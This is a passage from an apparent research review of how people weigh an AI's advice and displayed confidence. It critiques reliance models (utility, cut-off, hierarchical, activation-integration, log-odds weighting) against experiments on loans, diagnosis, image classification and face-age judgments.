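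Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the gap between +0.96 and −0.09 as confirmation bias. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement. But the Bayesian benchmark doesn't predict this symmetry, because people who switch answers report their confidence in the new one. Suppose the AI displays 75% confidence on two-choice questions, and one person starts out 60% sure and another 80% sure.

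| Initial self-confidence | After the AI agrees | After the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | Switches, 67% sure of the new answer |
| 80% | 92% | Keeps the old answer, 57% sure |
| Average change | +17 points | −8 points |

Both people give the AI exactly the right weight, but agreement raises their average confidence twice as much as disagreement lowers it. A small average drop after disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bias.

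The people who kept their diagnosis provide better evidence. In the example, the person who keeps their answer loses 23 points after disagreement and would have gained only 12 after agreement. In the experiment, people who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed lost 0.36 points, whereas people gained 0.96 after agreement. This suggests that those who kept their diagnosis gave disagreement too little weight. But they were probably also the people who trusted the AI least, while the figure for agreement includes everyone.

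Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Kappes and colleagues, in which people saw a human partner's judgment and could then change how much they had bet on their own judgment. People took account of the strength of the partner's opinion when it agreed with theirs, but not when it disagreed. This pattern can't fully describe how people respond to AI advice. It implies that higher displayed confidence would reassure people who already agreed with the AI but persuade no one else, whereas people in several experiments switched to an AI's answer more often when it displayed more confidence.

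People's confidence can also fall when AIs disagree with each other. When Tsuchiya and Baba showed people several AIs' predictions, average confidence ratings rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points if the AIs were unanimous and fell by about 0.2 points if they were split. Both changes were statistically significant on all three tasks.

### What the switch rate misses

The switch rate leaves out every case where the person initially agreed with the AI. *Beyond AI advice*, for example, calculates how often people accept AI advice using only cases where they first disagreed with it. In the self-diagnosis experiment, this would exclude half of the trials, including nearly all of the large gains in confidence. It would also count people who kept their diagnosis but became less sure of it as unaffected by the AI.

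The excluded share can be even larger. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people agreed with the AI both before and after seeing its advice in 69% of cases, but their confidence still changed. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points before the advice to 3.0 points in the final decision, and it was smaller when their final decision matched the AI's.

When a person and an AI agree, it is often a mistake for the person to move their confidence towards the AI's displayed confidence. Agreement from an independent AI should make the person more confident, even when the AI's displayed confidence is lower than their own.

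These changes in confidence matter when the decision depends on how sure the person is. A patient who becomes more confident that a symptom is harmless may not see a doctor, even though the AI has not changed the patient's own diagnosis.

### When both make the same mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI assistance. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, AI advice that matched a pathologist's own error reinforced it, an effect called "false confirmation". Time pressure weakened the effect.

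Agreement with an AI should reassure people less when they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and an AI on 65.3%. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between two AI models. If every item had been a two-way question, an answer that both gave would be right 76% of the time with independent errors, but only 69% of the time with a correlation of 0.41. Agreement should then raise the groups' confidence by about 7 points instead of 13.

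*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, and strongly so on a set of forecasting questions. Prompting the models to reason differently from people, for example by arguing against the human forecast, did not reliably remove the correlation.

AI advice can also create shared errors. In their second study, Colombatto and colleagues removed three important steps from each AI-written plan and randomly assigned who would see the plans. People who saw them included 18% of the missing steps in their own plans, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. Some of the agreement between a person's final plan and the AI's would therefore come from the person overlooking the removed steps.

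Amin and colleagues analyse what happens when people treat an AI's advice as independent although it is partly based on evidence they already have. With little overlap, the advice helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, because they count the shared evidence twice and gain little new information, but a sufficiently strong AI can still help. With high overlap, it is always better in their model for either the person or the AI to decide alone. They also show that if an AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the overlap can stay about the same even as the AI becomes more accurate.

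## Models that predict whether a person accepts the advice

A *reliance model* is a fitted function that uses the AI's displayed confidence, the person's self-confidence and sometimes other features of the case to predict how the person will respond to the AI's advice. The simplest models predict only whether the person's final answer will match the AI's. Some compare the expected payoffs of accepting and rejecting the advice, some assume that people accept whenever they are unsure of themselves, and some estimate a table of switching probabilities without assuming a formula. These models can predict different effects from the same change in displayed confidence. For example, if a person is 80% sure of A and the AI recommends B, the models may differ on how the person's response changes when the AI shows 85% confidence instead of 65%.

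### Why the AI's confidence alone can't explain rejection

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, divide each decision into two parts. In the utility part, the person estimates how much accepting and rejecting the AI's advice are worth. In the selection part, they usually, but not always, choose the option they valued more.

Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points. If the person believes that the AI's answer is right with probability *b*, then:

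value of accepting = b − L(1 − b)

value of rejecting = (1 − b) − L·b

value of accepting − value of rejecting = (1 + L)(2b − 1)

In the most basic version, the person has no view of their own, so *b* is simply the displayed confidence. On a two-way question, the AI recommends whichever answer has the higher probability, so the displayed confidence is at least 50% and the difference is never negative. Accepting is therefore the better choice whether the displayed confidence is 51% or 99%. A heavier penalty makes the difference larger but can't make it negative.

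Wang and colleagues also tried a version with *probability weighting*, the tendency to treat a stated probability as if it were higher or lower than it is. They used this formula:

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When *k* is 1, the probability stays the same. A *k* below 1 moves it towards 50%, and a *k* above 1 moves it further from 50%. With *k* at 0.63, a displayed 65% counts as 60% and 85% counts as 75%. With *k* at 1.99, they count as 77% and 97%. But a probability above 50% stays above 50% whatever *k* is, so accepting the advice is still the better choice.

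In a model like this, only random choice can explain why anyone rejects the advice. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of randomness:

- The person picks the worse option at a fixed rate.
- The person picks the worse option more often when the two values are close. Economists call this a *logit* rule.
- The person sometimes repeats whatever they did on the previous question, and otherwise follows the logit rule.

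Of these models, the fixed rate, which predicts the same acceptance rate at every displayed confidence, did best when fitted to data. The estimated chance of repeating the previous action was zero. None of these models predicted as well as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

### Merging the two confidences

The obvious fix is to let the person's own view affect *b*. Wang and colleagues tested four rules for combining the AI's displayed confidence with the probability that the person gives to the AI's answer. Someone who is 80% sure of the other answer gives the AI's answer a probability of 20%.

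*Averaging* takes the midpoint of the two probabilities. *Naive Bayes* adds their log-odds, as the Bayesian benchmark does when errors are independent. *Mean log-odds* averages the two log-odds. *Adjusted naive Bayes* shrinks both probabilities towards 50% before adding their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the sum by a number *γ* between 0 and 1.

The table applies each rule to the person who is 80% sure of A. The acceptance rates use the logit rule with the lighter of the two penalties in the researchers' experiment (*L* = 0.5) and an invented sensitivity of 5. The last row uses an invented *γ* of 0.75.

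| Rule | Belief in B, AI shows 65% | Belief in B, AI shows 85% | Accepts at 65% | Accepts at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 42.5% | 52.5% | 25% | 59% |
| Naive Bayes | 32% | 59% | 6% | 78% |
| Mean log-odds | 41% | 54% | 19% | 66% |
| Adjusted naive Bayes | 36% | 56% | 11% | 73% |

Under all four rules, the favoured answer changes from A to B when the displayed confidence passes the person's own, which happens here between 65% and 85%. If people always chose the favoured answer, a researcher could not tell from their choices which rule they used. The rules differ only in how strongly they favour an answer, so the researcher has to tell them apart by how often people choose the less favoured one.

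Adjusted naive Bayes is the same as naive Bayes when *γ* is 1 and the same as mean log-odds when *γ* is 0.5. With enough data, it should rarely predict much worse than either, so if it predicts best, that is only weak evidence that people shrink both probabilities before combining them.

The researchers let the person's own judgment affect the selection part too. If the person agrees with the AI, they become more likely to accept than the two values alone imply, and if they disagree, they become less likely to. The adjustment grows with their self-confidence. With the logit rule, the whole model reduces to this:

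log-odds of accepting = s(1 + L)(2b − 1) ± g(self-confidence − 0.5)

Here *s* is the person's sensitivity to the difference in value, and *g* is the strength of the adjustment. The sign is plus when the person agrees with the AI and minus when they disagree. With averaging and an invented *g* of 2, the acceptance rates in the first row of the table fall to 15% and 44%. At 85% confidence, this person's merged belief slightly favours B, but they still keep A more than half the time because the model counts their own opinion twice, first in the merged belief and again in the choice.

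### The loan experiment

Wang and colleagues fitted these models to the choices of 404 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw 40 loan applications from a lending website and predicted whether each applicant would default. The applications listed details such as the interest rate and the applicant's income and credit score. An AI's prediction and its confidence appeared beside each application, and the person accepted or rejected that prediction. The researchers calibrated the AI's confidence, told participants it was calibrated, and gave no feedback. Participants earned 10 points for each correct answer. For each wrong answer, 190 of them lost 5 points and the other 214 lost 20.

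The study used a concurrent design, so participants did not give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. To estimate what they would have answered, the researchers had 211 other people judge loans without the AI and report their confidence. They then trained a neural network to predict the average person's answer and confidence for any loan. It predicted the answer correctly for 78% of loans, and its confidence estimates were off by 5.6 percentage points on average.

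An average of this kind can misrepresent everyone in the group. If seven people out of ten are 80% sure of A and the other three are 80% sure of B, the average belief in A is 62%, although everyone is 80% sure of their own answer. When the AI shows 65% for B, the averaging rule combines this with the average person's 38% belief in B to get 51.5%, and so predicts that the person accepts the advice. The same rule applied to each person separately predicts that seven of the ten reject it.

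Adding the person's inferred judgment to the selection part improved predictions with every combination of basic models, and adding it to the utility part improved them whenever the model used the logit rule. The best model used the judgment in both parts and combined the person's confidence with the AI's by adjusted naive Bayes. Wang and colleagues conclude that people combine their own opinion with the AI's.

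Better predictions alone do not support that conclusion, because "accepting" here means ending up with the AI's answer, even on loans where the person would have given that answer anyway. Someone who never looked at the AI's prediction would still "accept" it whenever their own answer matched it, and a model that included the person's own judgment would predict this well. The improvement shows that people did not simply defer to the AI, but part of it may come from agreement rather than from weighing the advice.

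The best model only matched the logistic regression, although its performance varied less between parts of the data. The regression used the loan's features and the AI's prediction and confidence, and was not based on any theory of how people decide.

#### A second test

In *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024), two of the same researchers retested the utility model on a different task. Fifty people each judged whether 30 patients had diabetes. For each patient, they saw a profile and the recommendation and confidence of an AI that was right 87% of the time. The researchers fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half.

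| Model | Decisions predicted correctly | Typical probability given to what the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Utility model | 73.9% | 56% |
| Logistic regression | 75.3% | 59% |
| The researchers' new model | 80.0% | 65% |

The last column converts the published scores into average probabilities (geometric means). Guessing would score 50%, so the utility model was not far above chance at estimating how likely each decision was, and it did worse than the regression.

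The new model starts with the weights that people give to facts such as age and blood sugar when they judge patients without AI. The AI's recommendation then shifts all these weights towards its answer, or away from it for someone who distrusts the AI, in proportion to the displayed confidence. Suppose someone is 80% sure of A, the AI recommends B, and a displayed confidence of 100% would move this person 1.8 units of log-odds towards B for this patient. Their belief in B becomes 45% when the AI shows 65% confidence and 54% when it shows 85%, so this model also predicts a switch from A to B at the higher confidence.

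However, a display of 50% would move the same person from 20% to 38%, even though an AI that is 50% confident provides no evidence for either answer. A model that predicts well overall can still be unreliable at some displayed levels, which matters to a designer who wants to use it to choose between those levels.

### What higher stakes change

Wang and colleagues also found that the average fitted *k* was 1.99 with the light penalty and 0.63 with the heavy one. They interpret this as people exaggerating moderate probabilities when little is at stake and playing them down when more is.

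The *k* values can't support this interpretation on their own. Probability weighting raises the odds to the power *k*, and adjusted naive Bayes raises them to the power *γ*, so the combined model's predictions depend on *k* and *γ* only through their product. A *k* of 1.99 is a strong distortion if *γ* is 1, but if *γ* is 0.5 the model is almost exactly plain naive Bayes with no distortion. Similarly, the adjustment in the selection part has one parameter for accepting and another for rejecting, but only their sum affects the predictions. The winning model has five parameters, but people's choices can determine at most three quantities.

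Comparing the merged belief itself, which depends on the product, is safer. For most combinations of human and AI confidence, people believed the AI's answer less with the heavy penalty than with the light one. The gap was largest when the AI's confidence was fairly low and the person's was close to 50%. With the heavy penalty, people's own view also had more influence on the final choice. They were less likely to accept the AI's prediction when they disagreed with it, and more likely to accept it when they agreed, than with the light penalty.

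The basic theory predicts no such change, because the penalty never alters which of two answers is better. One possible reason is effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either work out an answer or save themselves the trouble by taking the AI's. If the person expects to be right with probability P(own) and the AI with probability P(AI), they should accept when:

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − cost of effort / (reward + penalty)

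Suppose that judging a loan properly feels to a person like losing 3 points, and that they expect to be right 80% of the time if they do it. With a reward of 10 points and a penalty of 5, the last term is 3/(10 + 5), or 20 percentage points, so they accept advice shown with at least 60% confidence. With a penalty of 20, the term is 3/(10 + 20), or 10 percentage points, and the threshold rises to 70%. They would therefore accept advice shown at 65% confidence only when the penalty is 5, but would accept advice shown at 85% in both cases.

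This would explain why people in the loan experiment relied more on themselves when mistakes cost more, though the experiment did not measure effort. It also means that someone can rationally follow an AI they believe is less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions to counter this. The explanation suits concurrent designs best, because people in a sequential experiment have already done most of the work of deciding before they see the advice.

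### A cut-off on self-confidence

A simpler model leaves out the AI's confidence. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), assume that people keep their own answer if their self-confidence is above a cut-off and take the AI's answer otherwise. They adopted this rule because earlier studies had found that people accept more advice when they are less sure of themselves, and because the rule makes it easy to work out how to train an AI. They did not fit it to people's choices.

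With a cut-off of 75%, the person who is 80% sure of A keeps A whether the AI shows 65%, 85% or 99%. With a cut-off of 85%, they switch to B in all three cases, and would even if the AI showed 51%. A more flexible version lets the cut-off vary between decisions. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, this person accepts the advice 40% of the time, whatever confidence the AI shows.

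A model that uses only a cut-off on a person's self-confidence can't help a designer choose what AI confidence to display. The displayed confidence is not an input, so the model predicts the same result for every display.

Mahmood and colleagues instead used the rule to design an AI. If people consult the AI only when they are unsure, its accuracy matters only in those cases. The researchers therefore trained a "complementary" image classifier to give more weight to pictures that people find hard. The pictures showed five easily recognised objects, such as a church or a golf ball, and five breeds of dog. They compared the complementary classifier with a standard one in an experiment with 130 people.

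| Pictures | Standard AI alone | People with standard AI | Complementary AI alone | People with complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tend to be sure | 85% | 81% | 64% | 85% |
| People tend to be unsure | 61% | 57% | 70% | 65% |
| All | 73% | 68% | 67% | 75% |

People did better with the complementary AI even though it was less accurate overall. Its accuracy was 21 points lower on the pictures people tend to be sure about, but, as the cut-off rule predicts, this did not harm their final answers.

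Other rules also predict this result. For example, a person who considers every recommendation will still reject "golf ball" for a picture that is obviously a church. The researchers also did not measure how sure these 130 people were. They estimated self-confidence from how often people in a pilot study gave the same answer to a picture, and used a neural network to predict that agreement for the remaining pictures. The experiment is good evidence for training an AI to be strongest where people are weak, but it provides little evidence about whether individuals follow a cut-off.

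#### Where the rule fails

In the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that acceptance fell from 81.8% at the lowest self-confidence to 35.9% at the highest. If everyone had the same self-confidence cut-off, nearly everyone would accept the advice below it and reject the advice above it. Different cut-offs for different people could produce the observed decline, but only if everyone who accepted at the highest level would accept however sure they were, and everyone who rejected at the lowest level would never accept.

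A more serious problem for a cut-off on self-confidence is that people do respond to information about the AI. In the earnings-call experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, confident people accepted conflicting predictions nearly twice as often from the AI with the higher stated accuracy, where the cut-off predicts no difference. Unsure people barely responded to the stated accuracy, which fits the rule better. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of AI that sometimes withholds its advice, people's confidence in the AI's recommendations strongly predicted acceptance. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), on designing AI advisors that benefit people, also treats both the AI's reported confidence and the person's own as influences on acceptance.

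Some confidence displays may have so little effect that a model can leave them out without becoming less accurate. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found no significant correlation between an AI's confidence and switching, whether the interface showed a raw probability, a calibrated probability or no confidence at all. But each comparison used only 76 to 105 cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

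A better rule would use a cut-off that depends on both the person and the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives one for a person with a given level of self-confidence. This "switch-point" is the AI confidence level at which the AI is as accurate as the person. The person should keep their own answer when the AI's confidence is below the switch-point and take the AI's answer when it is above. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the switch-point is 80% if the AI is calibrated. If the AI is right only 80% of the time when it shows 90% confidence, the switch-point rises to 90%. This rule describes what people should do, but it could also model what they do if researchers estimated the switch-points from people's choices.

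#### Adding trust

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, keep the cut-off but make acceptance below it uncertain. Above the cut-off, people keep their own answer. Below it, they take the AI's answer with a probability that depends on how often the AI has agreed with them on the cases where they felt sure:

probability of accepting when unsure = 1 − share of confident cases where the AI disagrees

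One model assumes that people judge an AI by the cases they think they can check. If the AI contradicts a person on 30% of the questions they feel sure about, the model predicts that they will follow it on 70% of the questions they feel unsure about. Under this model, people may follow a less accurate AI more often. Suppose someone is right on 80% of the questions they feel sure about. A perfect AI would contradict them on the other 20%, so they would follow it only 80% of the time when unsure. If an AI copied all their confident mistakes instead, they would always follow it when unsure, because it would never contradict them on the questions they feel sure about.

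Amin, Yin and Khanna argue that no single AI can both earn trust and correct errors well. They propose two models, one trained to match people's judgments where people are confident and the other trained to be accurate where people are not. The person sees the advice of whichever model is more confident. On the kinds of pictures Mahmood and colleagues used, this method raised final accuracy to 75.1%, compared with 69.1% for a standard AI and 70.9% for the best single model designed around the same rule.

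Those figures come from simulated people programmed to follow the rule, with cut-offs between 60% and 80%, so they show what would happen if the rule were true. Displayed confidence is still not an input, so the person who is 80% sure of A keeps A whether the AI displays 65% or 85% confidence in B. With a higher cut-off, they might accept B, but with the same probability at both confidence levels. The display could affect acceptance only indirectly, for example by changing how people judged the AI's earlier disagreements, and the model leaves that out.

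### Inferring the answer a person never gave

Tejeda and colleagues accounted for the missing initial answer more carefully than was done in the loan experiment. In their 16-category picture-sorting task, they used each person's unaided trials to estimate what that person would have answered alone on the assisted trials.

The model has three steps. It first estimates how likely each person is to recognise each picture without help:

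log-odds of being right = discrimination × ability − difficulty

Each person has an ability, and each picture has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates skilled people from less skilled ones. The model treats a wrong answer as equally likely to be any of the other 15 categories. This is a simplification, since someone who misreads a cat will say "dog" more often than "keyboard".

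The second step estimates whether the person would have reported low, medium or high confidence. People who are likely to be right tend to report higher confidence, but the model adds noise, so someone can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

The third step covers the AI's influence. If the person's unseen answer matches the AI's, they keep it. If it doesn't, they switch with some probability *α*, which is what the researchers want to estimate. When the AI is right:

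probability of a correct final answer = P(right alone) + P(wrong alone) × α

If a person would recognise certain pictures 60% of the time alone, the AI is right on all of them, and the person ends up matching it on 84%, then 0.60 + 0.40*α* = 0.84. Here *α* is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and it equals 0.6. The model gives an estimate of *α* even though nobody observed the disagreements.

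#### A table instead of a formula

Tejeda and colleagues estimated a separate value of *α* for each combination of three levels of self-confidence, four bands of AI confidence and three classifiers, rather than assuming a formula for how *α* depends on confidence. This gave 36 values in total. Each participant worked with only one classifier, so 12 of the values applied to any one person. The researchers chose the AI confidence bands (0–35%, 35–57%, 57–78% and 78–100%) so that each contained about the same number of observations.

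Some combinations are rare for any one person, so the model is *hierarchical*, meaning that it treats each person's values as variations around the group average. When a person has given few answers of a certain kind, the estimate for that person stays close to the group average, and it moves away as they give more.

Someone who is 80% sure of A would probably count as highly confident. An AI confidence of 65% falls in the third band and 85% in the fourth, so this model, unlike the cut-off models, can predict that raising the AI's confidence will change the person's answer. But it treats 60% and 75% the same, and its prediction can jump suddenly between 77% and 79%. The participants saw shading rather than percentages, so a designer would need to retest the fitted values before using them for a numerical display.

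The table can represent almost any response curve. A formula such as averaging assumes a fixed relation between the effects of the two confidences, and its predictions are wrong if that relation is wrong. But the table needs far more data, and it cannot predict responses to a combination of confidences that nobody encountered.

#### What the experiments found

The 60 people in the concurrent experiment each classified 256 pictures, three quarters of them with the AI's help, and the 75 in the sequential experiment each classified 192. Everyone learned the correct answer after each picture. The researchers fitted the model only to the concurrent data, then compared its estimates with the switches they could observe directly in the sequential data.

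The model's fitted values and the observed switches showed similar patterns. People switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had a more accurate classifier. The agreement on self-confidence is especially useful because the researchers had required switching in the model to change in one direction across the three levels, as people seldom reported medium confidence. Only the observed switches could have contradicted that pattern. The model also reproduced the main trends in held-out answers, although it somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped.

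A model should include both the AI's confidence and the person's own. People tended to be surer about the pictures on which the AI was surer, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.47 depending on the classifier. Since high AI confidence encourages switching but high self-confidence discourages it, a model that included only the AI's confidence would underestimate its effect.

### How good people's choices were

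Tejeda and colleagues call a full set of switching probabilities a *policy*. To judge how good people's policies were, they generated random policies by drawing each probability between 0 and 1, then calculated how accurate people would have been with each one, given what they knew without help. The participants' average policy beat 97% of the random ones for the weakest classifier, 87% for the middle one and 92% for the strongest.

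These rankings are less impressive than they sound, because random policies are easy to beat. Many random policies accept advice less often when the AI is more confident. The best policies the researchers found always accept advice at some combinations of confidence levels and never at others, and a randomly drawn policy almost never comes close to that. With the strongest classifier, people's assisted accuracy was about the same as the AI's own, so someone who copied every AI answer would have ranked about as high.

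The result for the weakest classifier is more impressive because it was less accurate than people. Always copying it would have made them less accurate, but they used it selectively enough to improve. The researchers point out that the conditions were favourable. Most people are good at recognising everyday objects and have a fair idea of when they have failed to, and the feedback after every picture let them learn when to trust the classifier. The participants in the loan experiment had neither advantage. People who get no feedback may have much worse policies.

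A ranking also doesn't reveal what people got wrong. *Beyond AI advice* uses a model from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. It describes a person by two rates, the share of right advice they accept and the share of wrong advice they accept when they disagree with the AI. From these it separates the person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general readiness to accept it, which it calls *response bias*. The person's final accuracy is:

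P(both right) + P(only the person right) × (1 − share of wrong advice accepted) + P(only the AI right) × share of right advice accepted

In the earlier example of 200 two-way questions, the person and the AI are both right on 91, only the person is right on 39, and only the AI is right on 49. The table shows three ways the person might respond to the disagreements.

| The person | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy |
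|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 20% | 71% |
| Equally discerning but readier to accept | 60% | 37% | 72% |
| As willing to accept right advice but more discerning | 60% | 20% | 76% |

Accepting advice more readily helps only a little here, because the AI is only slightly more accurate than the person. It would do harm if the person were more accurate. Getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice helps more. The formula doesn't include displayed confidence, so comparing 65% with 85% would require measuring both acceptance rates under each display.

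## Models that predict how far a person moves

When people answer on a scale, a model that predicts only whether they accept advice misses smaller changes in their answers. Suppose two people are each 80% sure that a machine needs an expensive repair. An AI advises against it, and one person drops to 68% while the other stays at 80%. An acceptance model gives the same result for both, because both still think the repair is probably needed. But if the repair is worth its cost only when the probability that it's needed is at least 75%, only the person who stayed at 80% orders it. To cover such cases, a model has to predict the person's final probability.

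### Whether people move, and then how far

When people answer on a slider, many answers don't change at all after the advice and many others change a lot. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, account for this with an *activation-integration model*. The activation stage predicts whether the person moves the slider by more than a tiny amount, and the integration stage predicts how far they move it if they do. The model comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues' earlier comparison of human and AI labels. It resembles the dual hurdle model but doesn't treat adopting the advice outright as a separate response.

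Suppose someone is 80% sure of A. The model gives them a 60% chance of moving and predicts that they will drop to 40% if they do. A single-stage model might predict the weighted average, 56%, which this person is unlikely to report.

Each stage is a small neural network, a flexible function with about 600 adjustable numbers. Both networks use the same 12 inputs:

- the person's initial confidence and the AI's displayed confidence
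- whether the two agree on the answer
- each of the two confidences again, with a minus sign if the person and the AI disagree
- whether the person thinks the AI or an average person would do better on the task
- how much the person thinks they use AI in everyday life
- age, sex, education, socioeconomic status and programming experience

The researchers fitted the networks to 7,871 answers from 246 people, on the same four 32-question tasks as in the earlier study.

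| Task | People | Answers that changed | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 68 | 52.3% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Recognising a city | 79 | 55.7% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 49 | 34.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Predicting income | 50 | 47.5% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice, plus some random noise. Its confidence was roughly calibrated. The participants thought they were seeing an AI's advice, so the data can still show how people respond to such a display. But a crowd tends to be unsure about the same questions as an individual. A real AI might be 95% confident about a painting that most people find hard to date, and the networks were probably trained on few such cases.

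### How good the predictions are

The activation network scored an AUC above 0.81 on people whose answers were not used to fit it. This means that if we pick one answer that changed and one that didn't, more than 81% of the time the network gives the changed one a higher probability of changing, compared with 50% for guessing. AUC measures only this ranking, so it doesn't show whether people change their answers 60% of the time when the network predicts 60%.

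The integration network had a typical error of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 12.5 percentage points of probability. It explained 73% of the variance in how much people's answers changed (R² = 0.73). These figures imply that predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 24 points, roughly twice the network's.

However, the researchers fitted and tested the integration network only on answers that changed, about half of the total. A designer doesn't know in advance who will move, so the errors of both stages matter. Some of the 73% may also come from the simple pattern that people usually become surer when they agree with the AI and usually move towards the other answer when they disagree. Comparing the network with a model given only whether the person and the AI agreed would show how much the other inputs add.

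The activation network predicted the most movement when the AI was confident and wrong, although the network has no information about which answer is right. Most participants were right at first, so wrong advice usually contradicted them, and people move when advice confidently contradicts them. Some of those who moved kept their answer and only became less sure of it.

#### Why agreement has to be an input

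In a regression from the earlier study, the advice's confidence seemed to affect whether people moved but to have little effect on how far. A one-standard-deviation increase in confidence raised the odds of moving by 24%, but shifted the answers of people who moved by only 0.025.

That small coefficient is probably misleading. The regression counted a change as positive if the person became surer of their initial answer and negative if they became less sure. Confident agreement should make the change more positive and confident disagreement should make it more negative, so a single coefficient for both cases averages two opposite effects that can nearly cancel. The neural networks can separate these effects because each confidence value they receive has a sign that indicates agreement. The integration network predicted the largest changes when confident advice contradicted the person. When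 the advice agreed, it predicted the largest changes if the person was unsure and the AI was confident.

People also moved less often when the AI agreed with them, partly because the slider stops at 100%. With the earlier study's cut-off of 3.5% of the slider, someone who was already 97% sure couldn't register any agreement. Even someone who follows the benchmark exactly can fall below this cut-off. If a person is 96% sure and an independent AI agrees with 85% confidence, they should rise to 99.3%, a change of 3.3 points. If the AI disagrees, they should drop by 15 points. A low activation rate after agreement therefore doesn't prove that people ignore the AI's agreement.

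### A weighted sum of log-odds

A much simpler model has only two adjustable numbers:

final log-odds = own weight × log-odds from the person's view + AI weight × log-odds from the AI

This general form goes back to work by the economist David Grether in 1980, and Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of it to radiologists. Under the benchmark's assumptions, both weights should be 1. A weight below 1 means the person treats that source as weaker evidence than it is, and a weight above 1 means they treat it as stronger.

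The table shows the final belief in B for a person who is 80% sure of A, when the AI recommends B.

| Own weight | AI weight | AI shows 65% | AI shows 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 37% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 19% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% | 54% |

In the last row, the person balances the two sources correctly and so favours the same answers as the benchmark, but ends up with confidence too close to 50%. The ratio of the weights determines which answer the person favours, and their size determines how sure the person is. An acceptance model can capture the effect of the ratio but not the effect of the size.

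Giving the AI too much weight can do harm even if its confidence is calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues show that this happens when the AI's evidence is moderately strong. If the AI in the example shows 75%, the probability of B is actually 43%. A person with an AI weight of 1.5 estimates it at 57% and switches to B, the less likely answer. If the AI's evidence were very weak or very strong, they would make the right choice despite the excess weight.

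#### Problems in estimating the weights

People often drag a slider all the way to 0% or 100%, where log-odds are infinite, so researchers have to replace these answers with less extreme ones. Agarwal and colleagues capped probabilities at 5% and 95%, while other researchers have used 0.5% and 99.5%. If someone reports 100% and then drops to 80% after the AI disagrees, the fall in log-odds is 1.6 with the first cap and 3.9 with the second. The estimated weights can therefore depend on the researchers' choice of cap, especially when many answers are at the ends of the scale.

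The researcher also has to measure the evidence that people saw. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* fits a version of the model to ChatBench, a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions and then saw an AI's response. It estimates that they gave the AI 0.285 of the weight a Bayesian would. But it measures the AI's evidence by how often the AI answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts, and the workers saw only one response. The workers may have seemed unresponsive partly because they couldn't tell which questions the AI usually got right. This estimate is therefore a poor guide to how people would weigh a displayed percentage.

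The workers could still have improved their accuracy by following the stronger AI, GPT-4o, more often. They took its answer in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule based on the workers' confidence and the AI's success rate followed it in 92% of them, which would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With a weaker AI, Llama-3.1-8b, a similar rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, perhaps because the workers could judge the AI's reasoning as well as its answer.

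### When the AI gives no number

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested how people respond to advice of unknown reliability. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its recommendations.) They showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. An AI then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", with no confidence level, and participants could change their answer. About half were also told the AI's accuracy, both overall (76%) and for each age group. This information made little difference to how participants changed their answers.

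In 78.6% of the experiment's 60,252 pairs of answers, the person didn't move. The average movement was largest when the AI's answer contradicted someone who was nearly certain. People who gave at most a 10% chance of "over 21" went from 2.5% to 32% on average when the AI's answer was "over". People who started just below 50% moved up by only about 8 points.

The log-odds model predicts the opposite. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds moves a probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Kovach and colleagues therefore also fitted a model in which the person reads "More likely Over 21" as a claim that the probability is above some personal threshold. If their own figure is already above it, they don't move. If it is below, they go part of the way:

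final belief = (1 − AI weight) × initial belief + AI weight × threshold

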